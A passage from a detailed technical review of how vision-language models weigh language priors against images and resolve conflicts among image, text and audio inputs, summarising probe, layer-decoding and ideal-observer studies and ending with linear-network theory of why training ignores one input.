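The researchers also printed the name of the subject, such as "Adidas", above each picture, which lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. They think this confirms that the bias comes from text. But a model could also have learned from captioned photographs that Adidas shoes have three stripes.

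It isn't clear whether larger models are more or less likely to let prior knowledge override the image. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 67.94% of the time, compared with 52.56% for the 7-billion version. Their accuracies were close, at 13.87% and 16.62% respectively, because the smaller model made more errors of other kinds. Fang and colleagues, using a different task, suggest that larger models are better at using visual evidence to correct a misleading expectation. Both findings could be true, because a larger language model may know more facts and also make better use of an image.

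The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Grok-4, which averaged 30.72% and 17.71%. GPT-5 was very uneven, scoring 84.72% on altered chess positions but 4.76% on animals. Both models date from 2025, so these scores may not reflect the best systems in late 2026.

### What a linear probe can show

In the same paper's probe experiment, described earlier, the probe on the encoder's vectors scored 95.26%, while the full model scored 49.71%. That model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, is much smaller than the five above, with a language model of half a billion parameters. It answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals rather than guessing at random, and it was right about half the time because about half the animals had four legs.

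The projector probably did not lose the information. Further probes classified the two kinds of picture with 91.24% accuracy just after the projector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model, so some information that distinguishes them survived almost to the output.

This doesn't prove that the model used that information, or even that the information concerned legs. The researchers trained the probe on 5,598 labelled pictures, so it learned which direction in the vectors to read. The model had no such training and may never read that direction when it answers. The last-layer probe also read an average over many input positions, whereas the model predicts its answer from the final position. Information about the extra leg could be recoverable from the image positions without reaching the final one. The probe may also have detected traces of editing instead of the extra leg, because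 an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would need to change the relevant part of the vectors and check whether the answer changes.

As a control, the researchers used plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which don't usually come in a particular number. The probe reached 99.42% on the encoder's vectors, but the full model reached only 65.52%. The gap between probe and model was 34 points for rectangles and 46 points for animals, so most of the failure to use the encoder's information occurs even without a strong prior. The prior better explains why the wrong answer about animals is nearly always "four".

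Cropping the animal pictures to the legs, which leaves fewer cues about the animal, supports this reading. The share of five-legged animals that the model called four-legged fell to 78.30%, but overall accuracy also fell, to 41.95%.

### Captions with a missing word

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues reported tests of the language prior that used unedited images. Models had to fill in a missing word in a caption. In the main example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model that follows the words of the caption may answer "volleyball", a common beach sport that is also visible in the picture.

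They measure the strength of the prior by giving the model the caption without the image:

Language-prior score = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct word)]

If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 would give the same score, so the score measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other, not how confident it is overall. If the text-only answer is already correct, the score is exactly 0.5.

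The score comes from the combined model with the image left out, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the original language model had the same preference.

To find where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues divide the task into four stages. They test the first three with yes-or-no questions, and the fourth is completing the caption. They compare only captions that the model completed wrongly from the text alone. A case is biased if the model kept its wrong answer after receiving the image, and unbiased if it corrected the answer. The table gives the range of scores across four models.

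| Stage | Questions in the beach example | Biased cases | Unbiased cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the visual evidence | Is soccer being played? | 64–93% | 78–99% | 9.8 points |
| Identify the relationships | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | 74–89% | 89–98% | 10.7 points |
| Reject the misleading alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | 16–30% | 53–61% | 33.7 points |

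The false statement is hard to reject because the picture contains both women and volleyball. A model that detects both but doesn't track who is playing which sport will accept that the women are playing volleyball. It will also accept that they are playing soccer, so it can pass the earlier stages without understanding the scene. The prior makes the false statement even harder to reject by making it seem likely.

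However, the correct answer is "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the third, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern whatever its language prior. Some of the 33.7-point gap also comes from how the cases were sorted. A case counts as biased if the model completed the caption with the misleading word, so it isn't surprising that the model also agrees with the misleading statement. Adding first-stage questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether anyone is playing tennis, would help to separate a tendency to answer "yes" from trouble with relationships.

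When a model passed all three stages, the prior made much less difference. The five models completed 92.6% to 98.3% of captions correctly when the score was below 0.99, and 89.9% to 95.6% when it was 0.99 or higher. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.8 points, and the largest drop involved only 142 captions. A very strong prior sometimes overrides evidence that a model can report when asked directly, but in this test it usually didn't.

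Fang and colleagues also changed the prior by rewording captions. One caption described a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". When they replaced "up to" with "in front of", the prior for "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to the correct "face". They collected 100 such pairs for each model but selected them to show that the effect can happen, so the pairs don't show how often it does. They also acknowledge that rewording changes more than the prior.

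Across all 2,839 captions, all five models gave fewer correct answers on captions with higher scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because captions that a model can complete without the image get the lowest possible score and are easy anyway. Four of the five models were more accurate when the caption described more of the relevant scene. Human annotators measured this coverage by listing the visible facts that bear on the missing word and counting how many the caption mentioned.

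### The purple banana

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a much smaller effect. They recoloured objects in photographs to contradict the noun, such as a purple banana or a green stop sign, and put a box around the object. They asked six open models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The models reported the colour shown on 64% to 79% of clean images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, and the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the six models.

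This comparison measures the effect of the word "banana", which is only part of the language prior. A model can recognise a banana without being told what it is, so "yellow" may have an advantage in both questions. Naming an object may also help the model find it. For cars, cups and other objects with no usual colour, naming the object raised the probability by 0.00 to 0.09. If naming a banana helps as much, that benefit hides part of the prior's effect, and the full effect would be somewhat larger than 0.04 to 0.09.

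The prior can't account for all the remaining errors. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) asked three models about the colour of "this" object in ordinary and recoloured pictures. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the recoloured pictures, falling from 82.09% to 81.74% for LLaVA-NeXT, from 85.22% to 83.65% for Qwen2-VL and from 86.78% to 82.61% for Janus-Pro. Many errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange, which would occur even if the picture matched the prior.

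These findings differ from those of Fang and colleagues partly because the studies measured different things. The 33.7-point gap is between two groups of captions, sorted by whether the model got the right answer. Harder pictures are more likely to fall in the biased group, so the gap can be large even if the prior has a small effect. Xie and Alanwar measured the effect of one word directly by changing it and keeping the picture the same.

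The rest of the difference probably comes from how hard the visual evidence is to use. Colour covers most of an object, while an extra leg is a small detail that the model must find and count. The beach scene requires it to match each sport with the right group of people. Xie and Alanwar tested the effect of weaker evidence by gradually fading the colour in their photographs and adding noise. On clean images, naming the object lowered the probability of the colour shown by 6% to 12% in relative terms. By the fourth level of fading, the reduction was 10% to 36%, and it had grown in five of the six models.

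An ideal observer would also rely more on prior knowledge as the image got worse, so the models' growing reliance on it isn't necessarily a fault. Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate how much reliance would be justified, but their calculation failed a check on objects with no usual colour, where its predictions were off by as much as 0.32. We therefore don't know from this experiment whether the models relied too much on prior knowledge.

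The image can also override the prior when it shouldn't. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models a blue strawberry and asked, "What color are most strawberries?" The right answer is still red. On questions like this, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 84.17% with ordinary pictures to 37.91% with recoloured ones, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 87.13% to 47.48%. For questions about what is typical, these models relied too much on the image. A general shift towards visual evidence would make such errors worse.

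### Where the choice happens in the network

Golovanevsky and colleagues also traced how an answer develops across the layers of the language model. They used early decoding, which converts a layer's vector into word probabilities as if it were the last layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U σ(h_l))

Here h_l is the vector at layer l, σ is the network's final normalisation step, and W_U converts the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Comparing the scores for "red" and "blue" at each layer gives a rough picture of which answer is ahead.

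In these experiments, predictions first reflected the prior and moved towards the image in the middle and late layers. The shift was clearest when LLaVA-NeXT was shown a recoloured object and asked about "most" objects of that kind. The usual colour gained probability through the middle and later layers, until the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. When the question was about "this" object, the model had settled on the pictured colour by the middle layers and rarely switched.

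The pattern varies between models. For colour, the leading answer switched at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's trials, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. Early decoding can also mislead, because it applies W_U to middle layers when W_U was trained to read the last one. It could miss a colour that a middle layer represents in a different form.

Interventions give better evidence about cause. Golovanevsky and colleagues used recoloured pictures to measure the average difference between the model's internal vectors for "this" questions and for "most" questions. Adding this difference back as the model processed a question switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the prior to what the picture showed. Changing the vectors at these layers can therefore change whether the model answers from its prior or from the picture, but this doesn't show that the same layers normally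 determine which it uses.

Other studies look at attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions in the input. Work by Lietzow and colleagues, cited by Xie and Alanwar, traces the prior overriding the image to a few late attention heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Fang and colleagues, found that intervening on selected heads can push answers towards either the image or stored knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models encode the image correctly but go wrong when selecting between it and the prior.

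These findings are compatible if the late layers determine whether the output follows the image or the prior in each case. They locate the override in the language model, but fine-tuning on images may have created or changed the heads that control the outcome. Researchers could check this by comparing those heads with the same heads in the language model before it was joined to an encoder.

### Are altered pictures a fair test?

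Fang and colleagues object that tests with altered pictures depend on models being able to handle images unlike those they were trained on, which nobody has verified. A model might fail on a five-legged dog because it never learned to represent one, even if the language prior played no part. The objection is weaker for colour, since purple bananas are also rare and models usually identify their colour correctly. It is stronger for counting, where the evidence that the encoder registers the extra leg comes from one small model. Even so, people count the legs in these pictures almost perfectly after two seconds, so the error is a fault by the standard of human perception, whatever its cause.

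Visual illusions allow a better-controlled test. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model could answer "equal" either by comparing the circles or by remembering the famous picture. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities by making the circles actually unequal. They also made control pictures without the surrounding circles, and adapted 26 other illusions in a similar way. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered both a question asking whether the targets were the same and one asking whether they were different.

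GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. On the controls, it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second:

R = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

The drop was almost twice as large when the famous pattern was present, which is good evidence that GPT-5 was recalling the usual answer. Unfamiliarity with unequal circles can't explain the difference, because the control pictures contained them too. But GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered controls, where there was no illusion to remember, so some of its errors came from misjudging size, colour or angle. GPT-5 may have learned the usual answer from captioned pictures of illusions as well as from text.

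Not every model failed in this way. Claude Opus 4.1 did better on altered illusions as the change became larger, which Sun and colleagues interpret as competition between perception and memory. All the Qwen models had an R below 1, meaning they lost less accuracy on the illusions than on the controls. Sun and colleagues attribute this to limits in visual processing, but R can also be low when a model does badly on the original illusions and has little accuracy left to lose. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had an R of 0.13, but it gave the same yes-or-no answer to opposite questions in 46.82% of pairs. It couldn't reliably tell "same" from "different" in the question, so much of its failure may have had nothing to do with memory or vision.

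## Which input does a model follow when image, text and sound disagree?

A model can also receive misleading text in its input, such as a caption from another photograph or a false brand name in a web page's code. Many vision-language models from 2024 followed such text over the image, but later tests don't support a general preference for text. Which input a model follows depends on the task, the order of the inputs and how well the model can interpret each one. Researchers disagree about whether each model also has a stable underlying preference for one type of input.

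### Blind faith in text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and websites. They asked each question with each of three texts. A matching text supported the right answer, a corrupted text supported a wrong one, and an irrelevant text came from an unrelated Wikipedia article. For the websites, the model had to name the brand from a screenshot and the page's code, and the corrupted code contained a false brand name. The prompt warned that the text might be wrong.

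The researchers recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone. They then looked only at questions where those two answers differed, and counted which one the model gave when it had both inputs:

Text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The table shows this ratio for corrupted text, in per cent.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
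|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10 | 3 | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 | 49 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 52 | 80 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku | 83 | 48 | 77 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29 | 37 | 70 | 3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59 | 57 | 61 | 60 |
| Phi3.5 | 74 | 41 | 80 | 50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 68 | 83 | 68 | 23 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 74 | 87 | 81 | 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86 | 88 | 84 | 59 |

Deng and colleagues called the tendency to follow text over images "blind faith in text", but its strength varied by model and task. When a false description accompanied a photograph, LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy fell from 79.45% to 28.69%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.88% to 68.17%. Qwen2-VL followed false text 3% of the time on websites and 70% of the time in mathematics. Across the table, models followed false text more than half the time in 23 of the 40 cells.

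Following the text was also more reasonable than the phrase suggests. Deng and colleagues tested three of the models on descriptions of photographs without the photographs themselves. A matching description alone gave 84% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% to 78% for the photograph alone, so a true description was better evidence for these models than the photograph it described. The benchmark contains as many false descriptions as true ones, but a model that receives one question at a time has no information about that ratio.

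Some models followed false text almost as often as true text, or more often. On photographs, Claude Haiku followed the text 87% of the time when it was true and 83% when it was false. Qwen2-VL followed true text 13% of the time and false text 29%. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover only questions where the image and text answers differ, and these are not the same questions for true text as for false.

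The three LLaVA-NeXT models use the same vision encoder, so the fall in the ratio from 86% to 68% on photographs must come from the language model or from the training after the two were joined. On documents the ratio fell only from 88% to 83%, so a larger language model was not a general solution.

Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to give the text answer when they were confident from the text alone and unsure from the image alone, and the image answer in the opposite case. When the models were unsure from both, they often gave some other answer. Phi3.5, the only model in which the researchers changed the order of the inputs, followed the text more when the text came before the image.

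### The same passage as text and as a picture

To get an answer from a photograph, a model has to recognise something, while a sentence may simply state the answer. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed much of this difference by giving 13 models the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of the text, in black letters on a white background.

To find each model's existing answers, the researchers first asked it each multiple-choice question five times without a passage and kept a question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer and asked the question three more times in open-ended form. They counted the model as following the passage only if all three replies gave the passage's answer.

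The passages came from two datasets. In NQ-SWAP, the false passage is a real one with the answer replaced by another name. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage supporting the competing answer, so the two passages share much less wording.

If F_image is the share of questions on which a model follows the passage as an image, and F_text is the share on which it follows the passage as text, the image-over-text gap is

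G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

A gap of 100 means the model follows only images, −100 means it follows only text, and 0 means the form makes no difference. If a model follows 60% of passages shown as images and 40% of those shown as text, its gap is 100 × (60 − 40) / 100, or 20.

Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test with two passages, one as text and one as an image. Each supported a different wrong answer, and both contradicted what the model already believed. The researchers swapped which passage was text and which was an image, then averaged the results. The question always came after both passages. The table gives the gap between image and text for seven of the 13 models, where a positive number means the model favoured the image.

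| Model | ConflictQA, one passage | ConflictQA, image then text | ConflictQA, text then image | NQ-SWAP, one passage | NQ-SWAP, image then text | NQ-SWAP, text then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 79 | 85 | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 4 | −19 | −15 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2 | −19 | 66 | 5 | −12 | 17 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0 | −21 | 85 | 9 | −40 | 43 |
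| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5 | −82 | −86 | −10 | −31 | −43 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9 | −95 | −95 | −34 | −79 | −76 |

With one passage, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset. Lee and colleagues call this a weak but pervasive preference for images. The gaps on ConflictQA were mostly small, with 11 of the 13 smaller than ten in either direction. The large exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose published figures imply that it followed about 53% of the ConflictQA passages when they were shown as images and 21% when they were given as text. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures are about 41% and 30%.

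This is hard to reconcile with blind faith in text, but it doesn't refute the earlier result about photographs. An image of a passage is still language, and a model that reads it well gets the same sentences it would get from text. The one-passage test also sets the passage against the model's memory, so it measures how persuasive each form is, not which input the model follows when two disagree.

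When two passages disagreed, their order strongly affected which one many models followed. Reversing the order changed the sign of the gap in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. InternVL3-8B changed which source it followed in 66.55% of the ConflictQA pairs, compared with 4.35% for Claude and none for the smaller LLaVA.

The count of six models changing sign needs some care. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-SWAP with the image first, Lee and colleagues report a normalised gap of +33.10 but an absolute difference of −20.18 points, which can't both be right. If the negative figure is correct, seven models changed sign on that dataset. The six also include OmniVinci, whose gap barely moved, from 0.94 to −0.77.

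The effect of order mostly goes one way, so Lee and colleagues' description of the preferred modality as "essentially arbitrary" seems too strong. In seven of the eight models that changed sign on ConflictQA, the answer moved towards whichever passage came last, next to the question. GPT-5.4 didn't change sign, but its gap rose from 2 to 63 when the image moved to the end. A preference for the most recent source would explain most of this, but not the earlier study's finding that Phi3.5 followed the text more when the text came first, although that test used photographs and a different model.

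Claude favoured the image in both orders and LLaVA favoured the text in both, on both datasets, so position alone doesn't explain their preferences. Claude's preference was much larger on ConflictQA (about 80) than on NQ-SWAP (between 4 and 19). Lee and colleagues suggest that form matters more when the two passages differ more in content. In NQ-SWAP, 97.9% of the original and altered passages become identical once the answer is masked, while in ConflictQA none do.

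The gap has the same weakness as shape bias, since it leaves out answers that follow neither source. Claude's gap on ConflictQA is 79, but the absolute figures imply that it consistently followed the image in only about 38% of cases and the text in about 4%. In the remaining 58% it followed neither consistently, and may often have given the answer it learned in training. The models also faced different questions, because each was tested only on what it had already learned. After this filter, 442 pairs remained for Claude on ConflictQA and only 135 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

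Another experiment suggests why LLaVA and Qwen differ. LLaVA cuts an image into views of 336 by 336 pixels. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images the same way, its one-passage gap on NQ-SWAP fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. Preparing LLaVA's images more like Qwen's moved its gap only to −30.91. Smaller views probably make the letters harder to read. If so, part of LLaVA's apparent preference for text comes from difficulty reading the image.

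On ConflictQA, the smaller LLaVA followed about 77% of passages when it received only the image, so it could evidently read most of them. When a competing text was present, it followed the image in about 2% of cases, which poor legibility can't fully explain.

### How much weight should each input get?

A preference for text is a fault only if the image deserves more weight than the model gives it. For a numerical quantity, such as a position on a ruler, the ideal observer supplies an exact standard. Let σ_image be the typical error of an estimate from the image alone, and σ_text the typical error from the text alone. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weight on the image should be

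w = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

and the text gets the rest, 1 − w. Suppose the image gives errors of about 0.10 and the text errors of about 0.05. The two terms are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.0025 = 400, so w = 100/500 = 0.2. If the image suggests a position of 0.60 and the text says 0.50, the best estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52. The text is only twice as precise but gets four times the weight, because the formula squares the errors.

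Xie and Alanwar tested six open models against this standard. Each picture showed a line numbered from 0 to 1 with a red marker on it. The researchers made the picture less reliable in six steps by widening the marker into a blob and adding noise. A sentence also gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", at six levels of precision. On conflict trials, the positions given by the text and the image differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

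The researchers measured each model's errors in trials with only one cue and used them to calculate the weight it should have given each cue. A model that reads rulers badly should give the image less weight, so reading images poorly would not by itself count against it. The researchers then estimated the weights each model actually used from how its answers changed when the image or the sentence changed.

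All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer would. The researchers express the size of this adjustment as a slope, where 1 means the model's weight on the image rises as much as the ideal observer's and 0 means the model doesn't respond to reliability at all. The slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Those slopes come from a stricter standard than the formula above. If a sentence puts the marker between 0.4 and 0.6, the stricter standard rules out 0.7, whereas the formula's bell curve only makes it unlikely. The choice affects the slopes because the picture pointed outside the stated range on 39% of conflict trials. Under the bell-curve formula, the slopes rise to between 0.23 and 0.99, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B going from 0.69 to 0.99. The stricter standard seems fairer, since the models were told that both sources described the same marker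 and were not warned that the sentence might be imprecise.

The slope can also make a model's behaviour look more sensible than it is. Between 39% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, were exactly the value in the sentence or the midpoint of its range. Suppose again that the image suggests 0.60 and the text 0.50. A model that blends the two every time, with a weight of 0.3 on the image, averages 0.53. So does a model that never combines them but copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the picture on the other 30%.

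Some copying is justified. In one in six trials (about 17%), the sentence gave the position exactly, and an ideal observer who trusts such a sentence should repeat it. Even the lowest rate of copying was well above 17%.

The models didn't always lean towards text, however. With a sharp image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, far more than it should have. When the ruler was removed, which made positions hard to read, five models mostly ignored the image, giving it an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07 when the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20.

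Of the six models, the four built on a Qwen language model had the highest slopes. The language model may not be the reason, because the other two models, Idefics3 and Phi-4-multimodal, were also the worst at reading the ruler and differ from the Qwen-based models in other ways.

### Is there a stable preference underneath?

If a model follows whichever input is easier for it to interpret, counting how often it follows the text or the image does not separate its preference from its ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tried to separate the two. They made pictures of coloured shapes at 14 levels of difficulty, from a single large shape to a small one partly hidden among 70 others. A text gave the shape a different colour, either directly or indirectly, as in "the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings".

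They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible word. Entropy is close to zero when almost all the probability is on one word, and it grows as the probability spreads. For each conflict they measured H_text with the text alone and H_image with the image alone, and combined them:

Relative uncertainty = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

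The result is negative when the model is more certain about the text than about the image. For example, entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image give 2 × (−0.4) / 0.8 = −1.

In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text's relative uncertainty rose. The curves had similar shapes but different positions. Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the relative uncertainty at which it follows each input half the time, and treat this as its inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 prefers images, because it follows the text as often as the image only when the text's entropy is a third of the image's. The Qwen models had negative balance points, while the LLaVA models' were near or above zero.

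This can reverse a conclusion drawn from raw counts. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Zhang and colleagues found that this was mostly because these particular images were easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, because its balance point was more negative and it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

They also tracked which answer was leading at each layer of the network. The leading answer switched between the text's colour and the picture's colour more often when the relative uncertainty was near the balance point. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches near the balance point and 0.71 elsewhere. This is consistent with the two inputs being closely matched there, though the switches may accompany the model's choice without causing it.

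Lee and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and call modality preference "an artifact of the evaluation setup". Their results on input order are a problem for the idea of a single balance point. H_text and H_image are each measured with only one input, so reversing the order of the two inputs leaves both values, and so the relative uncertainty, unchanged. Yet the model's choice flips. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the balance point would have to change with the order, so it could not be one inherent number.

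The earlier paper has a similar problem. Its appendix repeats the measurement on further datasets, covering objects, materials, shapes and positions. The curve slopes downward every time, but the balance points "vary significantly across datasets". Zhang and colleagues interpret these shifts as different preferences for different kinds of data. That may be so, but a preference that changes with the kind of data is less stable than the word "inherent" implies.

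The measure of uncertainty could explain some of the shifts. It is a ratio, so entropies of 0.001 and 0.01 give the same relative uncertainty as 0.1 and 1.0, about −1.6. In the first case the model is almost certain of both answers, and in the second it is unsure about the image. Zhang and colleagues did find that balance points moved towards zero when total entropy was high. Entropy also measures confidence, not accuracy, so a model that is confidently wrong about pictures would appear to have reliable visual evidence.

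The objection by Lee and colleagues is also incomplete, because they didn't measure how uncertain each model was about each passage in each form. Some of the variation they found between models and datasets could therefore reflect ability, as the effect of LLaVA's image preparation on Qwen suggests. Only the order effect clearly can't be explained this way.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence relevant to both positions. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL images with contradicting text and blurred the images in three steps. When given only the text, the model gave the text's answer 87.85% of the time. The table shows how blurring affected its use of the image.

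| Image | Image alone, right answer | Both inputs, follows image | Both inputs, follows text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Blur 1 | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Blur 2 | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Blur 3 | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

At the strongest blur, the model could still answer almost two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but with both inputs it followed the image only 3.2% of the time. Pan and colleagues describe this shift as sharp. A sharp shift can be right when choosing between two answers, even though it looks like an overreaction. Someone who has to choose between two witnesses and can't average their accounts should pick the more reliable one every time, even if the difference is modest. An ideal observer's choice on each question would depend on how clear that image still is, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

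The blurring results support Zhang and colleagues' main mechanism, since weakening one input moved the choice towards the other. They also support Lee and colleagues' narrower point that a single overall figure gives little information about a model. On the same questions, Qwen3-VL slightly preferred images before the blur and overwhelmingly preferred text after it.

Average accuracy on each input alone doesn't fully explain which input a model follows. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL and three other models on the unblurred images. All four were about equally accurate with one input at a time, scoring 82.5% to 86.8% on images and 85.8% to 87.9% on text. When the inputs conflicted, Qwen3-VL favoured the image by five points, while Qwen2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 favoured the text by 21 to 27. The models may differ in preference, in Zhang and colleagues' sense, or in confidence, which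 average accuracy doesn't capture.

The differences between models look real, but each one holds only for a given input order and kind of material. The older LLaVA models leaned further towards text than the Qwen models in all three studies that compared the two families, which would be odd if preference were purely an artefact. Still, a single label such as "text-biased" is a poor guide to what InternVL3 will do when the order of its inputs is reversed. A direct test would measure each model's balance point twice, once with the image first and once with the text first. If the gap between the two measurements is about the same in every dataset, order is a separate influence that can be subtracted. If the gap varies, little of the model's preference may be inherent.

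These studies don't show whether the preference comes from the encoder or the language model, because they all tested complete systems. A language model that has never received an image has no preference between images and text to pass on, but it could pass on a simpler tendency, such as relying on whatever comes last.

### When one of the inputs is sound

Recorded speech carries evidence in both the words and the voice, and the two can conflict. Suppose a child reads out the sentence "I have been retired for ten years" and a model has to judge the speaker's age. According to the review in Xie and Alanwar, audio language models built on speech-recognition encoders tend to answer questions about a voice from the transcript, so they would likely judge the child to be old.

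This apparent preference for text may originate earlier in the system, in the speech encoder. An encoder trained for speech recognition has to preserve the words someone said, but it can do that well while losing much of how they sounded. Xie and Alanwar also report that the units some speech models use to represent meaning carry little information about who is speaking, and that other models' units discard most of the rhythm and intonation. If the encoder has dropped the sound of the child's voice, the language model receives nothing that conflicts with the words, much as with CLIP-blind pairs of pictures.

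The language model may instead receive information about the voice but follow the words. A linear probe for the speaker's age could help distinguish these explanations, as in the test with five-legged animals.

People's senses also influence one another, and sight does not always dominate. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes. In the ventriloquist effect, a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. The usual explanation is that hearing is more precise about time and vision is more precise about place, so each dominates where it is more precise. Some conflicts produce a perception that matches neither input. When a face mouths "ga" while the sound "ba" plays, people hear "da". A test that only counts which input was followed would score "da" as a failure to follow either.

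The ideal-observer formula extends to three inputs by giving each a weight of 1/σ² divided by the sum of 1/σ² for all three. If the image has an error of 0.10 and the text 0.05, as before, and a recording has an error of 0.10, the terms are 100, 400 and 100, and the weights are about 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. Adding the sound lowers the other two weights, but the text still has four times the weight of the image. If adding sound changed that ratio in a model while the reliability of the image and text stayed the same, the model would not be following the formula.

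The three-way conflicts in the study by Lee and colleagues don't test that prediction, because the third source was the model's own memory. Four of their 13 models, including Qwen3-Omni, also accept sound. Qwen3-Omni's gap on ConflictQA was 79 with the text first and −38 with the image first. Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, so if a three-way test used only one order, an effect of position could easily look like a preference between the senses.

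## Why does training lead a model to ignore one of its inputs?

Training changes a network mainly in response to its errors. If the network can get the training examples right using one input, it makes few errors that could lead it to learn to use the other. Which input it ignores depends on what information each one adds in the training data and, it seems, on how well the network could already use each one when training began. The mathematics is clearest for very small networks, and the most direct experiments involve robots.

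### Learning one input before the other

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long a simple network relies on one input before it learns the other. They studied linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies by weights and adds. However many layers there are, the output is

ŷ = W_A x_A + W_B x_B

where x_A and x_B are the two inputs, and each W is the combined effect of all the weights between that input and the output. The weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the squared error.

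With early fusion, the network combines the inputs in the first layer and processes them together in every later layer. With late fusion, each input has its own branch, and the network adds the results only at the end. An and colleagues' definition of late fusion, given earlier, is looser and includes models like LLaVA. In this scheme, LLaVA would be intermediate, because a whole language model comes after the point where image and text are combined.

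Early-fusion and late-fusion networks can compute the same functions but learn them differently. How fast a weight changes depends on the weights in the other layers, so learning is slow while they are all near zero and then speeds up. With early fusion, the later layers serve both inputs, and the network learns both at almost the same time. With late fusion, the weights in each branch have to grow separately. The network learns to use one input first, and the error then stays nearly flat until the second branch's weights are large enough to reduce it. The later the network combines the inputs, the longer it uses only one of them.

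Call the input that the network learns first A, and let t_A and t_B be the times at which the two weights get halfway to the level where they first settle. For inputs that are single numbers with an average of zero, the ratio of the times is

t_B / t_A = 1 + (|c_A| − |c_B|) / |c_B − c_A · v_AB / v_A|

Here c_A and c_B are the averages of y·x_A and y·x_B over the training data, where y is the right answer. v_A is the average of x_A², and v_AB is the average of x_A·x_B.

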